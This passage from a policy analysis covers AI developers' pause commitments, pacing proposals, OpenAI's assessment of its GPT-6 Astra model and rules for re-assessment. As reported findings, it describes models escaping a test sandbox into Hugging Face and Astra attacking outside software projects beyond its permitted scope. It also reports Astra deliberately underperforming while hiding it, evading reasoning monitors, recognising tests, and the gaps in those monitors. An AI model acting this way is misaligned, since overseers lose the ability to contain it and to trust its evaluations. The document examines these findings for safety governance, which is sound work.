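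The collective-action argument is much stronger against long pauses than against short ones. Under the 2025 rule, a pause could have lasted as long as it took to build the missing security, while a pause for a confirmatory assessment might last a month. At the recent pace of Anthropic's internal models, a month's pause might set the company back three or four points on its capability index. A rival could catch up by that much, but that loss is unlikely to end a leading company's ability to do safety research. The argument therefore supports dropping an open-ended promise to pause more than it supports making no promise.

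Short pauses still add up. If a company trains three leading models in a year and each activates the trigger, pausing for a month each time would take up a quarter of the year. To avoid stopping that often, the company would need a well-placed alert threshold or a limit on further training like the one in METR's template.

Pausing training from the trigger until the decision would also change the incentive that Williams and Freund describe, because the company would have a reason to reach an answer promptly instead of leaving the question open. It would still prefer a favorable answer, so an outside reviewer would be more important than without a pause.

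### The commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's July 2026 policy retains two commitments to delay development. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The commitments do not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help people make biological weapons.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then reduce overall risk at least as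 much as those competitors do, and delay its own work until it does.

These two cases leave a large gap. If Anthropic is level with one rival whose safeguards are weak, it has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither commitment applies. This is the close race that originally worried Anthropic. Uncertainty also favors continuing, because each commitment requires clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic expects to often lack the necessary information about other companies.

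Third, if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development to do so.

Anthropic softened this position in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other cases. It now says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. In their analysis of version 3.0, Williams and Freund had found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it had made regardless of what competitors did.

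Anthropic has since become more willing to slow down. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and announced two further delays. These actions are evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose the timing and length, and no outsider could have relied on it to act.

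### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his first public case for slowing down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically since about the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, and control the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology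 has great benefits. Amodei also believes that companies can build AI safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Under the speed limit that Gould and Bostock (2026) describe in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. The wait applies only to that internal use, so the company could keep training models in the meantime, and its researchers could keep using the previous model.

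A legal requirement to wait would partly answer Anthropic's collective-action argument, because no company under the law could gain on another by skipping the wait. The law would not bind developers in other countries, so Amodei's plan also includes coordination with China on AI safety, while the United States keeps its limits on exports.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the period could grow over time and that Anthropic has pushed back its next model. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the delay to that model's pre-training at six weeks or more, from November to January. Counting the pause in releases, Anthropic has now used three of the five kinds of pause in some form. All three allow more reinforcement learning on models that have finished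 pre-training.

Amodei has some support for a slower pace. OpenAI also wants one, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though that does not mean it would accept a 60-day wait. Many early objections came from people who want a stronger measure.

Gould and Bostock used a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that this proposal would not gain that much time.

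The exact figures depend on a forecasting model that nobody can yet check against events, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The wait removes only the extra help that the new model would give over the old one. But that extra help could be larger than "slightly" suggests. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic could not have used its August 2026 model for this research until about November, by which time it had a much more capable one. The wait might also have delayed the November model.

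Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days plainly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving toward a canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop and Amodei proposes only slowing down a little. Häggström calculates that the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, optimistically assuming six more generations of Claude models after recursive self-improvement takes off. The real delay could be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

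In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but disagrees about how much time is necessary. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

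Amodei and these critics differ mainly over how close researchers are to making very powerful AI safe. A modest slowdown could make a large difference if another year or two of work would be enough, but neither 14 days nor 90 will help much if the work will take many years. The dispute matters less for a confirmatory assessment, because even a pause that barely delays superintelligence can give evaluators time to finish before a company relies on the model to build its successor.

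### How much of an assessment fits into the wait

Anthropic's current 14-day wait is long enough for automated tests and for many of the short outside evaluations that companies have arranged before releases. It is too short for a fuller assessment like METR's month-long study of internal models, and shorter than the 20 business days that the European code considers appropriate for most risks.

Sixty days would cover a month of testing and decision-making, followed by the 30 days that Anthropic gives outside reviewers, but would leave no time to install safeguards. Heron's interval lasted 63 days, which included a month for safeguards but no outside review. Ninety days could cover all three steps if most of the safeguards already existed, but not if engineers had to build them from scratch, which took Anthropic at least seven months for ASL-3. Ninety days also would not reliably cover a large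 study with human volunteers.

A company can gain time by testing checkpoints before training ends, but then it has to show that the finished model is not much more capable. Waiting until training ends avoids this, because evaluators can test the same model that researchers will later use. The law would need to define the end of training carefully, because a company could declare a model finished, start the waiting period, and then give the model another round of reinforcement learning. Unless a substantial change restarted the waiting period, evaluators could again be testing an outdated checkpoint.

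A fixed wait gives the company less reason to rush the evaluators than a pause that ends with the assessment, because the company gains nothing if they finish early. But if the wait ends before they have an answer, it no longer prevents the company from using the model. Lawmakers could close this gap by making the wait last 60 days or until a decision based on the assessment, whichever is later. This would bring back some pressure to hurry, but only after day 60.

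## How OpenAI handled the interval for GPT-6 Astra

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It announced on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The interval lasted 28 days, compared with 63 for Heron.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test |
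| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 7 | OpenAI publishes this finding and restricts work on Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run is still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
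| November 17 | OpenAI publishes its assessment of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December 1 | AISI publishes a hacking test of both Astra models |

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons.

### The pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox meant to contain them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models, which did not include Astra, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym.

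OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next. In its research clusters, it immediately stopped any work that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause gave engineers time to attack their own research systems in search of weaknesses and to extend monitoring.

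OpenAI's explanations of this two-week pause differ slightly. On August 18, it presented the pause as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause only to Hugging Face and added that it had covered some of Astra's training. The dates support the September version. The pause was over by August 18, so it must have begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

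### The alarm and the interim safeguards

OpenAI based its preliminary conclusion on several days of internal tests, which showed large gains in hacking and agentic programming, and on expert judgment. It published the finding the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to slow the release of one of its own models because of cyber risk.

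In effect, OpenAI made a precautionary designation. From August 7, it required its strictest security for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and encrypted model weights. Astra work that did not yet meet this standard had to stop. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment research due to move first.

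OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of tools by Astra. Its general rule covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

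OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A real attack could therefore continue for about an hour after it is detected. Astra later needed 12 hours or more to break into well-protected software, but an hour is long enough to copy data or misuse a password. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models it covers.

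| Work that OpenAI paused | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | From July, until each kind of work passed a check |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models planned for release, including some for Astra | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Astra work below the stricter security standard | The August finding | From August 7, until each kind of work met the standard |
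| Larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra | Time to set higher safety and security standards for training | The large run restarted on August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | OpenAI gave no separate reason | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI slowed capability growth after the alarm but did not stop all training. It continued smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards, and some Astra training already met the new security standard. The hold on the large run probably made the most difference, because that run could have produced a stronger successor while evaluators were still studying Astra.

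The large run restarted four days before OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra. This was less risky because OpenAI was already applying its strictest safeguards, so confirmation would not have required new ones for the run. OpenAI had also made the restart depend on the safety of the training environment rather than the result of the assessment. But the run was for future versions of Astra, and nobody could yet test whether the new controls would contain a more capable model.

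### The confirmatory evidence

OpenAI's evaluators combined automated tests with long trials that experts supervised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives the results.

ExploitBench, an automated test, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But the flaws were already public and may have appeared in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw that it recalled.

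OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain much of the 61-point gap, although the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

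The new test shows why a confirmatory assessment cannot always consist of tests prepared in advance. Some of the software flaws it includes became public in August, so OpenAI was probably still assembling it around the time of the alarm or afterward. Without it, the perfect score on the old test would have been little evidence of Astra's ability to handle unfamiliar software.

OpenAI also considered results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on five tests.

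| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs operate without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used inside OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attack scenarios, average success rate | 59% | 27% |
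| ExploitBench, new version | Exploit recently disclosed flaws | 39.0% | Much lower |

The expert trials came closest to the danger that the Critical threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

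The results of these trials depended on how long they ran. The specialists would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the browser trial after a day. Stopping at the first success would have led them to overstate what Astra had shown, because that success was against a copy that was easier to attack than the real product.

Whether this evidence meets OpenAI's definition of Critical is a matter of judgment. The definition covers a model that can attack "many" hardened systems, as well as one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts described successes against two hardened products, which may not count as "many".

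Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard ones also went unsolved.

Astra's failures in Irregular's tests are compatible with its successes in OpenAI's, since the targets and the time allowed may have differed, but they show that it could not break into every target. OpenAI's conclusion was still reasonable, because the expert trials tested the dangerous skill directly and any test result is a lower bound on ability. A company that wanted to rate the model only High could have cited Irregular's report as a reason.

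### Whether OpenAI confirmed the same checkpoint

OpenAI has not said whether the checkpoint that prompted the alarm on August 6 was the one it confirmed as Critical. Its posts and the system card's account of the hacking tests refer only to "Astra". Elsewhere, the system card mentions several versions, including the "near-final, representative version" that Apollo Research tested.

The released model may have had more training than the August 6 checkpoint. After the July incident, OpenAI strengthened Astra's training to refuse harmful hacking requests, and some Astra training continued in August. Training had ended by September 1, since the results OpenAI published that day included a test it had built after Astra finished training.

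The uncertainty barely weakens the cyber finding. If Astra changed during August, it probably became more capable or more reluctant to help with attacks, and neither change would make a Critical designation too strict. Which checkpoint was tested matters more when a model is found to be below a threshold, because a little more training could raise it above the threshold. OpenAI made such a finding when it judged Astra's ability to speed up AI research to be below High.

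A system card could easily resolve the question by giving the date of each checkpoint and the tests run on it. Outsiders could then also measure how much time passed between a model gaining the abilities and the preliminary trigger. OpenAI ran its preliminary tests over a few days, but without the checkpoint's date, outsiders can't tell how long Astra had already had these abilities.

### What remained unproven at release

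OpenAI judged on September 1 that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards had to protect against criminals using the model and against harmful actions by the model itself. The evidence was stronger for some safeguards than for others.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that screen conversations. In a test using cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test did not include the classifiers, so the complete system should do better. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that got Astra to help develop attacks. The company introduced countermeasures and was still testing them when it published the system card.

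To limit misuse, OpenAI also restricted Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Defenders need demonstration attacks to learn which flaws are dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write one under ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, so much of the protection depends on how well OpenAI vets people and whether criminals can take over a vetted account.

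The safeguards against Astra's own actions were harder to assess. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in about 55% of attempts at maximum effort, and Astra never did. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

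AISI found failures in a different simulation, where it gave Astra a difficult security challenge and internet access appeared to be available by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects, for example by trying to slip malicious code into them under a false identity. It went outside the permitted area in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so AISI could not tell how likely it was to do the same in reality.

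Apollo Research had only three days for its tests. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behavior under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. The version for customers runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can pause many conversations but not every kind of API request. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

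OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that could read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model ever did this without instructions, OpenAI would probably be unable to catch it reliably. This makes any future finding that a model is safely below a threshold harder to trust. It doesn't weaken the Critical finding, since Astra could hardly have pretended to succeed in the expert trials.

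### GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later

OpenAI ran a new assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra instead of carrying over the earlier result. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a separate section of evaluations for Critical cyber capability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the findings, and the table compares them with those for the previous generation. Sol is the cheaper model in each generation.

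| Model | Assessment published | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | Critical | High | Below High |

The flagship reached High in AI self-improvement 75 days after OpenAI found its predecessor below that level, and the cheaper model reached Critical in cybersecurity eight weeks after OpenAI rated its predecessor High. The earlier findings may have been correct for the older models, but a customer who assumed that the next Sol would need the same safeguards would have been wrong.

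The safeguards did not improve as steadily. OpenAI found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and changed when they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with openly admitting the High finding, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most". Mowshowitz also takes little comfort from similar alignment scores, expecting tests to become more misleading as models improve.

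### AISI's test of both models

AISI published its own hacking results on December 1 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The paper describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers put the network through a security review and did not deliberately plant any way to break in, so a model has to find a route by itself. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could make them do.

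GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

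These results support OpenAI's September decision and fill a gap in its evidence. Most of OpenAI's published tests concerned finding and exploiting individual flaws. Zero Energy requires a complete attack on a protected network, which is closer to the other part of the Critical definition. The network was simulated, so the results do not prove that either model could break into a real company's systems.

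On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that had tracked only FrontierCyber, where growth was more gradual, could have been badly surprised by the jump on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is much less useful for measuring growth from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, because both models reached the top of its scale.

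### Criticisms and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical capability quickly, but it should have had a warning earlier in the model's development. Its trigger was that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it confirmed that capability less than four weeks later. Unless Astra improved a great deal in August, it was probably at or very near the threshold at the time of the trigger, which left almost no safety margin. A 28-day interval requires only a small margin, about 1.2-fold in effective compute if effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 1.4-fold if it grows 81-fold.

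OpenAI was also late to strengthen its security. It admits that before the summer it did not monitor all training runs and all tool use by its models. It strengthened its research systems only after models had broken out of them. Some of those improvements were already under way when the alarm came on August 6, so an accident involving other models had left Astra better protected. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points out that a model near the Critical level increases reliance on "exactly the containment that keeps failing".

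OpenAI responded that, according to its later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). This gives customers some reassurance, but it also suggests that OpenAI's research models had weaker protection than its products. However, evaluators often test models with their safeguards switched off. The changes OpenAI made in August are a better response because they apply to training and internal testing as well as to release.

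Another objection is that OpenAI assessed its own model and safeguards. Its staff ran the expert trials, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, and its leaders decided they were good enough. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives the company a reason to release a model with strong hacking skills. It may even benefit from the Critical label, since security customers could take it as a sign that the model is powerful.

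OpenAI can reply that it published its finding within a day, invited government agencies and safety organizations to test the model, and reached a stricter conclusion than Irregular's results alone required. AISI's December test makes it hard to argue that OpenAI exaggerated Astra's abilities. The objection is much stronger when applied to the safeguards. The public has only a summary of the internal report on them, and the outside testers who looked at Astra's behavior said they had too little time or could not test everything.

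Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. The Next Web called pausing a fragile practice and doubted that it would continue under commercial pressure. OpenAI resumed its large run within weeks, but only after holding it back for at least ten days beyond the two-week pause, a delay that it said greatly set back its research.

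OpenAI also conceded that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work and that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking. This tradeoff is reasonable in the first weeks after release, when jailbreaks are most likely to turn up and the company has little experience with the safeguards. It becomes harder to justify if attackers gain access to similar models elsewhere while defenders are still waiting for approval.

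No outside body had to approve these decisions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. AISI tested Astra's behavior before release, but its Zero Energy results appeared 117 days after the alarm, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market. Independent confirmation could influence a release only if it arrived about four times as fast or the release waited for it.

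## What sets off another assessment

OpenAI ran a new assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it higher on AI self-improvement than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released 75 days earlier. Developers cannot repeat weeks of expert trials for every small update, so they need rules for when an earlier assessment is no longer enough. A re-trigger is such a rule, or the event named in the rule, that calls for a new assessment of a model or its successor after an earlier assessment has begun or ended.

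### Four kinds of re-trigger

| Kind | Example | What the developer checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-based | A fourfold gain in effective compute | Scores on automated tests | Misses gains that the tests do not measure |
| Time-based | Six months of better elicitation | The calendar | Comes too late when progress is fast |
| Change-based | A new training stage, tool or group of users | A record of the developer's own changes | Misses what outsiders change |
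| Comparison-based | A model more capable than any already analyzed | Differences from earlier models | Depends on which earlier model the developer picks |

Anthropic's 2025 policy required further testing after a fourfold gain or once a time limit had passed. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order it at other times. This discretion was useful because the rule required about a month of work for a fourfold gain but none for a 3.9-fold gain.

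A time-based trigger needs no measurement, and it applies even if the model's weights haven't changed. But a fixed date doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. It can come too late, or it can come when almost nothing has changed, in which case the evaluators spend a month confirming what they already knew.

Change-based triggers respond to particular events. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy that companies can adapt, has a developer run light tests at these points:

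- at each twofold gain in effective compute (a growth-based trigger)
- after each phase of post-training
- before more teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or other new abilities
- before the model runs significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

A material change in the model's capabilities, its behavior or the way people can use it leads to a full assessment. The developer runs several of the tests before the change, to find out what a model does with a new tool before anyone relies on the combination. A busy company would have to run a great many tests, so most of them have to be light. The developer can also test only for changes it knows about.

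With a comparison-based trigger, the developer asks whether a new model is significantly more capable, or riskier, than the models it has already analyzed. The developer can use any evidence, including the impressions of experts who have used both the new model and earlier ones. This flexibility is useful when no single score measures the risk. However, the developer has to decide how large a difference counts and which earlier model to use as the baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can keep the trigger from ever firing.

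### How small steps can escape notice

Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then releases ten updates, each with 15% more effective compute than the one before. The company's rule calls for a new assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute.

| Update | Gain over the last release | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15-fold | 1.15-fold |
| 3 | 1.15-fold | 1.52-fold |
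| 5 | 1.15-fold | 2.01-fold |
| 7 | 1.15-fold | 2.66-fold |
| 9 | 1.15-fold | 3.52-fold |
| 10 | 1.15-fold | 4.05-fold |

If the company compares each update with the last release, the gain is always 1.15-fold and the trigger never fires. If it compares each update with the last fully assessed model, the trigger fires at the tenth update, and a twofold trigger like METR's would fire at the fifth.

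Lowering the threshold for comparisons between releases would not help much, because a 15% step is hard to detect. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it equals about 16 days of the industry's progress at the 2025 pace. A score of 50% on a 200-task test typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction by chance, which could easily hide such a small gain.

Anthropic's internal models gained 6 points on the company's capability index between August and September 2026 and another 4.5 by November. Suppose a rule had required another assessment after an 8-point gain. Neither step would have triggered one if Anthropic had compared each model with the previous one, but comparing the November model with the August model would have, because the total gain was 10.5 points.

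A company that compares each update only with the previous version can miss a needed assessment without meaning to, since frequent small updates are a normal way to improve a product. A company that wanted to avoid an assessment could also split a large update into ten small ones. Using the last fully assessed model as the baseline prevents both.

A time limit is a second protection, and it matters most when growth is slow. If growth is ninefold a year, for example, a six-month deadline comes before the tenth update.

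### Google's test for a material change

Google has used the safer baseline since at least version 3.1 of its framework, published on April 17, 2026. It carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it uses a shorter procedure:

1. When a post-training run ends, evaluators compare the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment. They consider its origin, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
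2. They decide whether the checkpoint has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
3. If it does, they decide whether the increase could materially undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. They may run light versions of the early warning evaluations to check that it is still below the relevant thresholds.
4. If the answer to both questions is yes, the new version needs a full assessment before external release.

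For example, suppose Google considered a model safe because it could not carry out a serious cyberattack. Google would fully test a new version that was much better at finding software flaws, because that improvement might undermine the argument that the model is safe. Much better translation would also be a material improvement, but it would not affect that argument.

The second condition saves much unnecessary work, but it relies on Google having stated precisely why the earlier version was acceptable. If the stated reason was only that the overall risk was low, evaluators have little to check the new version against. The light tests in step 3 are optional, and without them evaluators might miss a gain in one dangerous skill.

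Another weakness of this test is that both conditions must hold. A post-training run can make a model easier to misuse without making it more capable, for example by weakening its resistance to jailbreaks. As worded, the test would not require a full assessment in that case, though Google could still order one or respond through its monitoring.

As a limited exception, Google may also give a model to a small number of trusted testers without a full assessment if the responsible internal group finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is sensible when the testers are looking for problems, but a long trial with many testers would be hard to distinguish from a release.

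### Anthropic's analyses between reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses comparison-based triggers to cover the time between regular Risk Reports. When a trigger is met, Anthropic must publish an "off-cycle" analysis of how the individual model's abilities and behavior affect earlier conclusions about risk.

One trigger is the public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed. The analysis then covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research, as relevant. The other trigger is a model that only Anthropic's staff use but that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than every model already analyzed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish its analysis. This second trigger doesn't cover weapons, presumably because Anthropic's staff are a much smaller danger than the public.

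The 30 days start on the date Anthropic determines that the model poses such risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Suppose Heron's developer followed this rule, began using the model internally on March 2 and made the determination on April 13. The analysis would be due on May 13, after 72 days of use. Slow determinations are a realistic concern because there is doubt about when Anthropic crossed its automated-research threshold.

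Even so, the rule is better than no limit on internal models. Each Risk Report must also cover models that staff began using since the previous report, if their risks were high enough to put them in scope. Anthropic has to explain how it decided to use them and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. A late or poor decision will therefore eventually come up for review, although the model may have been in use for months by then.

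Anthropic's baseline can shift more easily than Google's, because a model counts as already analyzed if its risks appear in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. If each of the ten small updates came with a system card that briefly discussed its risks, each would become part of the baseline for the next. None would be significantly more capable than the one before, so no off-cycle analysis would be due.

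This matters a great deal if Anthropic uses each system card mainly to report that little has changed since the last release, and less if every card contains a serious assessment. The regular Risk Report covers all publicly released models, so it should catch the accumulated gain within six months, but that is a long time when progress is fast. Anthropic could close this gap by comparing new models only with those it has covered in a full Risk Report.

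### The European code

The European Commission's code is more specific about what should prompt a new assessment. A company that signs it must choose and justify trigger points for light tests throughout a model's life. These can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses per answer, or the tools and systems it can reach. If the light tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident raise concerns, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

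A full assessment is compulsory before a model goes on the EU market. After that, a company must repeat the process and update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the company itself had said would invalidate its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, behavior or available tools have changed materially, or will.
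- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or evaluators now have materially better methods.

This is much broader than Google's test, because a model can need a new assessment even if its weights and benchmark scores have not changed. A better method of testing an old model could be enough to trigger one.

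The deadline depends on who caused the change. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. If the change has another cause, the company must act within "a reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define. The company must get each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first submits an interim report with its main reasons for proceeding.

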